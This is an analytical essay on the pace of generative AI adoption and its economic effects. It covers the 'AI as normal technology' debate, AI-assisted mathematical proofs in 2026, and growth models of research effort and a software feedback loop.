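Regular use of generative AI has grown faster than use of the personal computer or the internet did. About 40 percent of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, according to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* by Bick, Blandin and Deming. The personal computer reached 20 percent after three years, and the internet reached about 30 percent three years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995.

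These comparisons depend on the starting dates. Fink and colleagues date the internet from 1983, and using that date would make its early spread look much slower. Dating generative AI from 2020, when OpenAI began offering its GPT-3 model to software developers, would add two years to the time it took to spread.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that the comparison ignores price and hours of use. A personal computer cost thousands of dollars, while anyone with a phone or laptop can try a chatbot for free. *Lab vs. Life* (2025), an essay by the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, quotes them as writing that generative AI may even have spread much more slowly than the personal computer, depending on the measure.

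Measured by number of users, generative AI has spread much faster at work than computers did. About 25 percent of employed Americans used a computer at work in 1984, three years after IBM launched its personal computer, and about 47 percent did in 1993. Generative AI reached 45 percent in three and a half years.

Measured by share of working hours, computers in 1984 may have been ahead of generative AI today. If workers who used computers in 1984 spent more than a quarter of their time on them, computers helped with a larger share of all working hours than generative AI does now. That seems likely for typists and data-entry clerks, though less so for managers. But many people in 1984 were using terminals connected to large central machines, a much older technology than the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is therefore plausible if we count all computer use as personal computer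 use, but doubtful otherwise.

### Saved time and missing profits

Workers' estimates imply that generative AI was saving 2.2 percent of working hours by mid-2026. If workers had turned all of that time into extra output, productivity would have risen by about 2 percent since ChatGPT's release, or 0.6 percentage points a year. Crafts estimates that steam, at its peak, added 0.38 points a year to British growth, and the studies Triplett reviewed put the contribution of computers at about 0.2.

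The comparison may make AI's effect look too large, because the AI estimate relies on workers' impressions, while Crafts and Triplett used economic accounts. Workers may overestimate how much time they save, and they may use it for longer breaks or work of little value. But if the savings are real, small ones across many jobs could soon matter as much as steam did.

Another official survey found similar results. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), a quarter of people who had used AI at work in the past week said they would have needed less than one extra hour without it, and another 31 percent said one to two. The Real-Time Population Survey implies an average saving of about two hours for each weekly user. *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure of 11 hours a week, but it comes from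 a research institute run by Glean, which sells AI software to businesses. The lower official estimates are therefore probably a better guide to the whole workforce.

No clear effect had appeared in the wider economy by May 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that month that the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's dangers, accepts their view of its economic effects so far. Thompson pointed out that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. This is weak evidence against a gain of half a percentage point a year, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary swings in growth, but much stronger evidence against a sudden economic transformation.

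Many more firms use AI than profit from it. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 88 percent of organisations used AI in at least one part of the business, but only 39 percent reported any effect on operating profit. An international survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues (2026) found that more than 80 percent of firms had seen no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. Executives expected larger gains than workers did, and Allen warns that senior leaders may feel pressure to present AI as a way to improve efficiency.

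One explanation is that firms have added AI to their old ways of working, much as factory owners first used electric motors to turn their existing shafts. In an article summarised by the HBS AI Institute, Karim Lakhani, Jen Stave and Jared Spataro argue that the main obstacle is usually the design of the organisation and rarely the quality of the model.

The fastest growth has been in general office use. In MarketBeat's *Microsoft's Copilot Daily Users Surge 5-Fold*, Microsoft executive Judson Althoff says the company's Copilot assistant had five times as many daily users in late 2026 as a year earlier. He adds that adoption is still at an early stage in core business processes such as managing supply chains, where the savings might be larger.

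### Narayanan and Kapoor's four speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025 and clarified it that September. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to affect society through the same chain of steps as other powerful technologies, such as electricity and the internet, which they also consider normal. Each step limits how fast the next can go. The table follows Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference.

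| Stage | Example | What limits its speed | How to measure progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same ideas | Benchmarks |
| Product development | A code editor with built-in AI | Models that can do a task often can't do it reliably | Studies of how much a product helps its users |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn, and some uses need proof of safety | Surveys |
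| Adaptation | Products tailored closely to each person | Organisations, laws and habits have to change | Economic statistics |

Invention depends partly on the later stages. AI companies have already trained their models on most of what the internet can teach, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect further progress to depend on learning from real use. *Lab vs. Life* compares chess with driving. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because developers had to test each improvement on real roads. Progress in medicine and economic policy may be even slower, since experiments can harm people and societies limit how many they allow.

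Benchmarks can make a model look closer to a useful product than it is. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but answering exam questions isn't a lawyer's job. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the easier a task is to score, the less it usually resembles professional work.

In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that use lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes are dangerous, and they expect AI to spread most slowly there. The medical software company Epic, for example, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

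*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that the high adoption figures for doctors don't contradict this, because most of the reported uses are fairly safe. In surveys by the American Medical Association, a majority of doctors said they used AI, but that included turning dictated notes into text. Only about 12 percent used it for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023.

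Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between a capability being available and people using it. OpenAI can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight. Yet almost a year after it released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on a given day. Use rose sharply once ChatGPT began selecting the model automatically. The low initial use supports their view that access alone isn't enough, but the later rise shows that a better product can remove some of the need for users to learn.

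They are less convincing about ChatGPT's early growth. It reached 100 million users in about two months but had apparently only doubled to 200 million a year later, which they took as a sign that growth slows once curious early users have tried it. But Microsoft's figures imply that about a billion people were using generative AI by mid-2026, so the slowdown was temporary for AI tools as a whole.

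### What would prove them wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI's economic effects will be slow and that the world will look much the same in 2027 as in 2025. They expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. They also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

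The forecasting prediction is the easiest to test. It would survive if AI systems only matched teams of experts, but a clear and lasting lead would refute it. Even if it were refuted, the economic argument could still be right, because better forecasts alone would not make companies reorganise faster.

That argument is harder to refute. Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis "almost tautological", since hardly anyone denies that technologies affect society through use. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045 in detail because they think the outcome depends on choices people have not made yet. Researchers could check their speed limits, though. A jump in national productivity growth within a few years would count against them, as would hospitals or courts letting AI make important decisions unsupervised soon after it became able to. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely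 to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, and that they would then probably be wrong about most of their argument.

### Replies from critics

Scott Alexander's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written for the AI Futures Project, disputes the claim that advanced AI will be slow to spread. AI differs from electricity in that people can use it on devices they already own. An office with computers and an internet connection can start using a new model the day it is released.

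Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but expect it to speed things up only slightly, because gaining access was only one of several delays. But for factories, the lack of affordable power was probably the main delay before about 1914. Without a similar delay, AI could spread considerably faster than electricity did, even if reorganising takes just as long.

AI may also help firms adopt it. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that it might adapt to existing jobs, whereas employers had to change jobs to suit earlier technologies. It might learn a company's software, read its records and work out what its staff need. This would help most where a shortage of skills delays adoption, and much less where a regulator or manager has to approve the change. But in 2025, OpenAI was still sending its own engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. *Lab vs. Life* adds that slow firms may have to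 speed up because faster rivals could take their customers.

The most serious challenge is that AI companies can use their own systems without waiting for anyone else. In the scenario *AI 2027*, which Alexander helped to write, a company develops superintelligence mostly inside its own laboratory, where many AI researchers watch its experiments and stop the unpromising ones early. Such a company could skip most of the delays in the last two stages because it would not need hospitals or law firms to adopt anything. It could do this first in programming and AI research, where computers can check much of the work, as they now check mathematical proofs.

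Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the laboratory. This argument is strong for medicines and power stations, which still need trials and construction crews. It is weaker for software, where the people developing AI are also among its most important users. National surveys of workers can't settle this disagreement, because a few thousand employees at AI companies would hardly affect the average.

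### How ordinary is the spread?

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel thinks AI's spread has been ordinary, even boring. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) describes adoption as social learning. Hype encourages people to experiment, early adopters show others what is possible, and most people wait until a tool is obviously useful. They then keep what works for them and forget the rest. This fits Bick and colleagues' finding that workers who have used AI for one task tend to try it on others. But Vinsel says little about how long people take to adopt a tool. Farmers also learned about hybrid corn from one another, yet some regions switched within a few years while others took much longer.

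In *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls AI a "rounding error in everyday life". During a few weeks off for a wedding, he used AI only for searching and for creative work such as a seating chart. The industrial revolutions gave ordinary people cheaper clothes, indoor plumbing and electric light, while AI has so far given them few new physical goods. Lambert sees the present as the first five years of a fifty-year spread.

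Lambert also expects AI to become as fundamental as electricity to office and professional work, if it isn't already. That work makes up roughly half of the American economy. Lambert fears that if only that half benefits, a political backlash could do to AI what one did to American nuclear power. AI's slow spread in daily life may therefore hide much faster change in some jobs, and might even contribute to opposition to AI.

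A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent gives a rough sense of the pace. On that curve, the share of American workers using generative AI for their job has grown at a rate of about 0.29 a year since 2024. At that rate, the share would take about 15 years to climb from 10 to 90 percent, half as long as the electrification of factory power took. The share of working hours that generative AI helps with started much lower. If it kept growing at its recent rate, it would reach 50 percent around 2037 and 90 percent in the mid-2040s.

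Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't bring a transformation in the next few years, and this pace would be too slow for one. But it is much faster than their comparison with electricity suggests. In 1899, seventeen years after Edison began selling electricity, it supplied less than 5 percent of factory power. Generative AI was used in more than 5 percent of working hours in under four years, though help with an hour's work may be a much smaller change than a new source of power.

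The projection could easily be wrong in either direction. Many jobs consist mostly of physical work or care, so the ceiling may be far below 100 percent. More capable systems could speed up adoption, or make the curve a poor measure of AI's role. The survey covers people's own working hours, so it would miss much of the work that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, do while nobody is at the computer. Althoff says Microsoft's platform for managing agents already has more than 50 million of them.

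## What AI has done for invention so far

AI helped with only about one in sixteen American working hours in spring 2026, but it was advancing much faster in mathematics. That September an AI system solved a problem that had been open for about 90 years, and in November a mathematician working with AI proved a conjecture from 1859. AI has also produced new results in biology, but researchers have to wait for experiments to learn how valuable those results are.

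### Why software can move faster than machines

Copying a trained AI model costs almost nothing, so a company with enough chips can run thousands of copies at once. It can also replace them all with a better version in the middle of a job, whereas a mill owner who wanted a better steam engine had to buy it, install it and write off the old one. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company ran about 10,000 AI agents on one problem and moved them to a newer model when it became available.

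Software is also quicker to test than machinery. A computer can often run new code within seconds, so an AI agent can try hundreds of changes in a day. Some faults in Cornish steam engines appeared only after months of running day and night.

Within AI, software has improved faster than hardware. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) report in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* that better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024, a factor of about 2.8 a year. For hardware, they compare a $349 graphics chip from 2007, which performed 0.3 trillion calculations a second, with a $299 chip from 2024, which performed 15.1 trillion. The price of a calculation fell by a factor of about 59 in those 17 years, halving roughly every three years. If both trends held, training costs would fall by a factor of about 3.6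 a year.

The price of using AI has fallen faster still. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. AI can also complete longer tasks than before. The evaluation group METR measures software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and found in 2025 that the length of task AI could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That length was about an hour in early 2025, so the trend implied about eight hours by the end of 2026. By then AI agents often finished tasks that would take a person a day or more, so progress had at least kept up with the trend.

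### Four results by elapsed time

The table shows how long AI took to produce four results in 2026, three in mathematics and one in cryptography. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

| Result | Earlier human work | Time AI took | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations can break down | Open for about 90 years | 88 hours | 17 hours, including translation into Lean |
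| Riemann hypothesis | Open for 167 years | 41 days, with a mathematician | 1 day |
| Finite simple groups, translation into Lean | Proof announced in 1983, gap filled in 2004 | 24 days | Included |
| Attack on the HAWK signature scheme | Two years of expert review | About 60 hours | Included |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's proof shows that they do if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. On 1 September, the company set its agents to work on several famous problems and some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and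 passed the most useful ideas from one group to another.

The effort was much larger than the elapsed time suggests. If all 10,000 agents had worked the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, about as much as 440 people work in a year. The programmer Simon Willison estimates that OpenAI's output across all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public prices of its GPT-6 Astra model. Navier–Stokes accounted for 130 billion of the 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) produced, so its share would be about $6.5 million. That fits the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI executives gave reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

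The 88 hours also exclude earlier human work. OpenAI began its work after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a version of the Euler problem. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work, but can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. The rumour itself may also have saved time by suggesting that such problems could be solved.

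The Riemann hypothesis states that certain zeros of a function, which show how prime numbers are distributed, all lie on a single line. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude raised the share of these zeros known to lie on that line from at least 41.6 percent to at least 67.2 percent. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

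Alpöge dates the first step towards the full proof to 6 October and the last to 16 November. Alpöge first guided the work towards a promising combination of ideas, and Claude then took over much of the argument, including parts of number theory that Alpöge knew less well.

The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in some 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents that translated the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean. The agents found 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, along with many small errors. 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) ("Dozens of agents take on a giant of mathematics in 24 days and find a 40-year-old flaw") reports that mathematicians had needed 1,221 pages to fill one gap, two decades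 after the proof was announced as complete. The agents spent the 24 days mostly translating and repairing the existing proof, so that time isn't comparable to the decades mathematicians spent discovering it.

HAWK, a method of signing digital documents that is meant to withstand quantum computers, was a candidate for an American standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack that significantly weakens it. The work cost about $100,000, and the researcher who guided it was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography, according to The Hacker News (2026). The larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to break.

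HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack, PostQuantum.com reported. They could act quickly partly because nobody had deployed it. Replacing a signature scheme that banks and browsers already used would probably take years, as replacing working water wheels did.

### Checking and understanding a proof

The Riemann proof has about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for a person to read. One checking program accepted it in about 28 minutes and another in about three, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) ("Proof of the Riemann hypothesis completed with Claude and verified in Lean"). Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that people use several checkers because they are written in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

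Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified the proof a day after its release.

Someone still has to make sure the computer is checking the right statement. This was fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean's library already contained a definition of it. It took longer for OpenAI's October proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists took about two weeks to confirm the Lean code matched the problem. They added that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page version of the proof in ordinary language.

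Understanding the Riemann proof is also taking longer than checking it. Alpöge released only the Lean code, and admitted not having mastered much of the mathematics around it yet. A version in ordinary language had run to more than 250,000 pages. Five days after the announcement, a group at Anthropic posted a Lean proof of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent as long as the original. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide for human readers, but its November draft still relied on thirteen steps that it did not prove.

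Mathematicians can already use the Riemann hypothesis as a proven fact, and many earlier papers worked out what would follow if it were true. But much of the value of a famous proof usually comes from methods that people can apply to other problems. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains such methods. If it does, AI could read and reuse them too, so progress may not have to wait for people to learn them.

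### How much sooner did AI get there?

Knowing how long AI took to solve a problem isn't enough to tell how much time it saved, because nobody can observe when people would have solved the problem without it.

Fermat's Last Theorem offers the best comparison of AI and human speed, because people were already doing the same job. In 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard began a project to translate the theorem's proof into Lean. SiliconANGLE reports that mathematicians expected this to take several years, but Anthropic says Claude did it in 11 days, working largely on its own. If the human project would have taken five years, Claude was about 165 times faster. However, Claude was translating a known proof and could build on methods that people had developed for the purpose.

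AI could have brought a proof of the Riemann hypothesis forward by decades or only by months. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof. But another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had drafted a 900-page proof without AI and shared it with colleagues months before Alpöge's announcement. They are still checking it. If it is correct, people would have had a proof at almost the same time without AI.

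Some problems may have gone unsolved mainly because too few people worked on them. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". AI can supply the equivalent of many more researchers like him. But Witten thinks the other half of the problem is still far from solved, because nobody has laid similar groundwork for it.

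Other problems may have gone unsolved because people believed a mistake. Mathematicians had asked since 1947 whether a six-dimensional sphere can have a "complex structure", a consistent way of describing its points with complex numbers. An influential 1996 paper asserted that it can't. In August 2026 Alpöge used Claude to show that it can. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that the 1996 paper may have been one reason people had failed to find the structure.

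These cases also make AI look more capable than it is, because companies publish their successes. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, notes that OpenAI solved ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each, but that OpenAI did not say how many others it had tried. If it succeeded on one problem in ten, each solution would cost closer to $20,000 once the failed attempts were included. That would still be cheap, but AI would have failed to solve most of the open problems of this kind that it was given.

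### Results that computers can't check

AI has made the fastest progress where a computer can check whether an answer is right. An agent working on a proof can test each step, discard what fails and try again. Developers can use the same check in training by rewarding a model whenever its proof passes.

Suppose a researcher takes a week to develop an idea, and AI cuts this to an hour. Developing and testing the idea becomes about 165 times faster if a computer can run the test in one minute, but only 1.2 times faster if the test takes a month in a laboratory. Laboratories can test many ideas at once, but this helps less when each idea depends on the results of the last test.

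Protein design falls between the two. Many drugs work by attaching to a target in the body, and designing a protein that does this has usually taken months. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude designed such proteins in a 48-hour session, using up to 12,500 hours of chip time. Claude could screen its designs with software that predicts a protein's shape, but only laboratory tests could confirm that they worked. Adaptyv Bio judges Claude at least as good as an expert at running protein design tools, but not yet able to cure diseases. A protein that binds to its target would still need clinical trials.

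Some of the time AI saves is on tedious work. According to Adaptyv Bio, researchers could spend hours just getting a protein prediction program to run before AI could help. Saving those hours lets a laboratory start its experiments sooner but doesn't make the experiments faster.

### AI research on AI

Much of AI research is writing code and running experiments on a computer, so it might speed up almost as much as mathematics. How much AI research has sped up so far is still uncertain.

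Williams writes that proving the Riemann hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical optimisation that makes AI models more capable, so the proof may be an early sign of faster progress in AI. But skill at such problems may not carry over far beyond mathematics and coding, and Williams concludes that nobody knows for sure.

AI probably already does more in coding than in any other part of AI research. Baily and colleagues compared how people in different research occupations use generative AI and found that programmers were the most likely to hand a task over to it, doing so in more than half of their requests. But a count of requests doesn't measure how much time programmers saved, or how much of that time they spent improving AI.

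Training a large model also takes time, no matter how quickly AI writes the code. OpenAI began training the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof on 28 August and was still training it on 8 September, three days after the agents found the proof. Researchers can run several experiments at once if they have enough chips, but they have to wait for each one to progress before learning from it.

Choosing what to study may also limit how much AI can speed up research. Suppose AI does all the coding and experiments, but people still make that choice. If choosing took 10 percent of the original time, then by Amdahl's law research could become at most ten times faster. But AI might reduce the need for good choices by trying many more ideas.

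### AI as a general-purpose technology and a method of invention

Baily and colleagues looked for signs that generative AI meets the three criteria for a general-purpose technology. The surveys of workers and firms show that use is spreading. By May 2026, 31 percent of job advertisements in the American information sector mentioned AI skills, up from 10 percent in 2021, though the average across all sectors was only 7 percent. Other companies are building products on top of AI, from coding assistants to software that helps robots navigate. The technology also keeps improving, as the falling cost of training shows.

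Baily and colleagues assessed AI as a method of invention by considering four parts of research. AI can help with observation by filling in missing parts of an image, such as a blurred picture of a distant galaxy. It can analyse collections of text too large for researchers to read themselves. "Digital twins", computer models of a physical object or process, may let small teams do work that once needed a large institution. AI can also draft grant applications and literature reviews, but Baily and colleagues are unsure whether this saves time once someone has checked the drafts.

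Their evidence that researchers use AI is stronger than their evidence that it leads to more discoveries. Scientists account for a much larger share of conversations with Claude than of employment. After a sudden rise in 2023, about 60 public companies a quarter began to mention AI in connection with research, but a company can mention AI to impress investors. The number of American patents related to AI rose by about half, but most of that rise had happened by 2019, before ChatGPT existed.

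The mathematical results from later in 2026 are better evidence, because they are themselves discoveries. They also bear on a doubt Baily and colleagues raise about whether generative AI can find the underlying structure of a problem or only applies rules of thumb. Rules of thumb alone seem unlikely to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But mathematics starts from exact definitions, and AI might still struggle to find the laws behind untidy laboratory data.

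In *Generative AI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) find clear signs that generative AI is both kinds of technology, but they still expect its effect on productivity to take a long time to arrive. They point out that engineers knew the computer's basic principles roughly fifty years before the productivity surge. They also note that earlier information technology, including older kinds of machine learning, already contributes to growth. If that contribution is fading, generative AI will have to replace it before growth can rise.

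## The argument for a century of progress in a decade, and what could limit it

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in a decade by greatly increasing research effort, meaning the total thinking that people and AI devote to research. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, while AI's was on course to grow about 25-fold a year at the time of publication. Once AI does as much research as people do, total effort would grow at close to AI's pace. They expect AI to reach that point within two decades, and perhaps well within one, and the decade of rapid progress to begin soon after.

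In a conservative scenario, AI companies can no longer enlarge their training runs, but software efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year and the supply of chips for running AI doubles every year. AI research effort would then grow fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over a decade. In an aggressive scenario, it would grow a hundred-trillion-fold.

One company's chips could already run a very large AI workforce. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. If AI matched expert researchers without needing more computing power than it does today, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million of them, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. MacAskill and Moorhouse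 estimate that the world has about ten million human researchers.

### How much more research effort is needed

More researchers do not speed up progress in proportion. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation from growth economics:

Ȧ/A = αS^λ A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, Ȧ/A is its growth rate, S is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if people doing research at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". If λ is 3/4, having a hundred times as many researchers makes progress only about 32 times as fast.

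The exponent β describes "fishing out", the tendency for people to find the easy ideas first. MacAskill and Moorhouse set it at 2.4, based on estimates for the whole economy from 1930 to 2015. At that value, doubling the level of technology cuts its growth rate by about four fifths unless research effort rises.

Technology grows at a steady rate only if S^λ rises as fast as A^β. The steady rate is therefore

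λ × (growth of research effort) / β = 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year

This is growth in total factor productivity. Over a century, productivity grows by a factor of about 3.5, so a century of progress in a decade means the same growth in ten years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate the required research effort, S, in two steps. To make technology advance ten times faster immediately, S^λ has to rise tenfold, which means multiplying S by 10^(4/3), or about 21.5. Ideas then get harder to find at ten times the previous rate, so research effort has to grow by 40 percent a year instead of 4 percent to maintain that pace. Over ten years, this growth multiplies research effort by about 29. The total increase is 21.5 × 29, or roughly 620-fold.

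The sudden jump at the start makes the sum easy but is unrealistic. If effort instead grows at a constant rate and ends the decade F times higher, the equation gives

years of progress = ln(1 + 0.392(F^λ − 1)/ln F) / (0.0392λ)

where a year of progress means a year at the historical rate. When effort grows by its usual 4 percent a year, the formula gives ten years of progress in ten years, as it should. β drops out because every version of the model has to match the same past growth.

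| Returns to parallel effort | Rise needed with a sudden jump | Rise needed with steady growth | Years of progress from a ten-million-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (λ = 1) | 290-fold | 850-fold | 320 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse's value (λ = 3/4) | 620-fold | 2,600-fold | 280 |
| Square root (λ = 1/2) | 2,900-fold | 25,000-fold | 220 |

Steady growth requires a larger rise because little extra progress happens in the first few years. Even so, the conservative case has 400 times as much research effort as the most demanding entry in the table. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the conservative case would bring more than 300 years of progress, slightly more than the formula gives for their value of λ.

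The conservative case assumes that software keeps improving rapidly without larger training runs, which may be too optimistic. But the extra chips alone would multiply research effort about 1,000-fold over the decade, which is equivalent to about 80 years of progress under the formula. If the formula is right, the argument depends much more on whether research could use so much extra thinking than on an exact forecast of AI's growth.

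The equation may fail at this scale because λ probably falls as researchers multiply. They would divide up the easily divided work first, until most of what remained had to happen in sequence. MacAskill and Moorhouse credit the economist Phil Trammell with an alternative in which progress depends on the logarithm of research effort:

Ȧ/A = θ ln S

They choose the units so that a small increase in today's effort has the same effect as before. A ten-million-fold rise in effort then makes progress only about 13 times faster. If effort grew steadily over the decade, progress would reach that speed only at the end and would average about seven times the usual rate, giving some 70 years of progress. This estimate assumes that new ideas don't get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that under this equation "the case no longer seems clear".

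*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) illustrates the objection with a robot factory. However many of today's engineers join the team, the factory won't be twice as productive ten minutes later, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds. Researchers also need ways to divide their work and to share and combine their results. Trammell calls these "parallelization technology" and argues that at any moment they limit how many researchers can be useful.

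AI could raise that limit. Copies of a model can start with identical knowledge and read one another's results without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time gain from replacing human teams with AI. After that, progress would depend on how quickly coordination improved. If it improved as fast as the number of AI researchers grew, the standard equation would still hold. If it improved more slowly, AI might bring a slower acceleration, or a higher but constant growth rate. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for the same length of time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

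### The software feedback loop

Research effort could grow much faster than in the conservative case if AI improved its own software. In this software feedback loop, AI systems that do research make AI software more efficient, so the same chips can run more or better systems, which improve the software further.

Feedback of this kind is common and usually fades. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library, including those designing the next photocopier at Xerox, but this did very little to improve photocopiers. An AI loop could also fade. The first generation of AI researchers might double the performance of the next, which might then improve its successor's performance by a factor of only 1.5.

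Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on the same two kinds of diminishing returns. Let Q be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour devoted to improving it:

growth rate of Q = cE^λ Q^(−β)

Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Doubling the software's efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so E rises in proportion to Q, and the growth rate becomes proportional to Q^(λ − β). The growth rate rises as software improves only if λ is greater than β. Economists usually state this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. In the long run, each 1 percent increase in research labour improves software by r percent.

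For technology as a whole, MacAskill and Moorhouse's values give an r of only 0.31, so a loop with those returns would fade quickly. Returns seem to be higher in software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued from past data that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. But the 90 percent ranges are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and two of the three include values at which the loop would fade. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even.

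Chan and colleagues calculate how much progress would speed up using the averages of the central estimates, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of software quality would take about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, AI progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. Unlimited further doublings would then fit within the next two months, so the model has to break down before those two months are up. They accept that it does, since some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware has a maximum speed.

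A λ of 1.40 is also hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, as if they helped one another more than they duplicated work. The data may determine the ratio of λ to β better than either value separately. With the same ratio but a λ of 3/4, the tenfold speed-up would take about two and a half years instead of one and a half. The ratio itself may be too high. AI companies were adding chips rapidly during the period it comes from, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the chips.

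Evidence from current AI research suggests that the loop is not yet strong enough to speed up by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds up two effects of a 1 percent improvement in software: its direct effect on how easy the next improvement is to find, and its effect through more capable AI. Progress accelerates without additional people or chips if the two together speed up improvement by more than 1 percent. In the equation above, the direct effect is 1 − β and the effect through AI is λ, so the condition is again that λ exceeds β.

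Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI benchmarks, made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Engineers' reports suggest a gain of about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. The calculation is rough, but Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. Their result is compatible with Chan and colleagues' estimate, which assumes that AI has already taken over all of the research.

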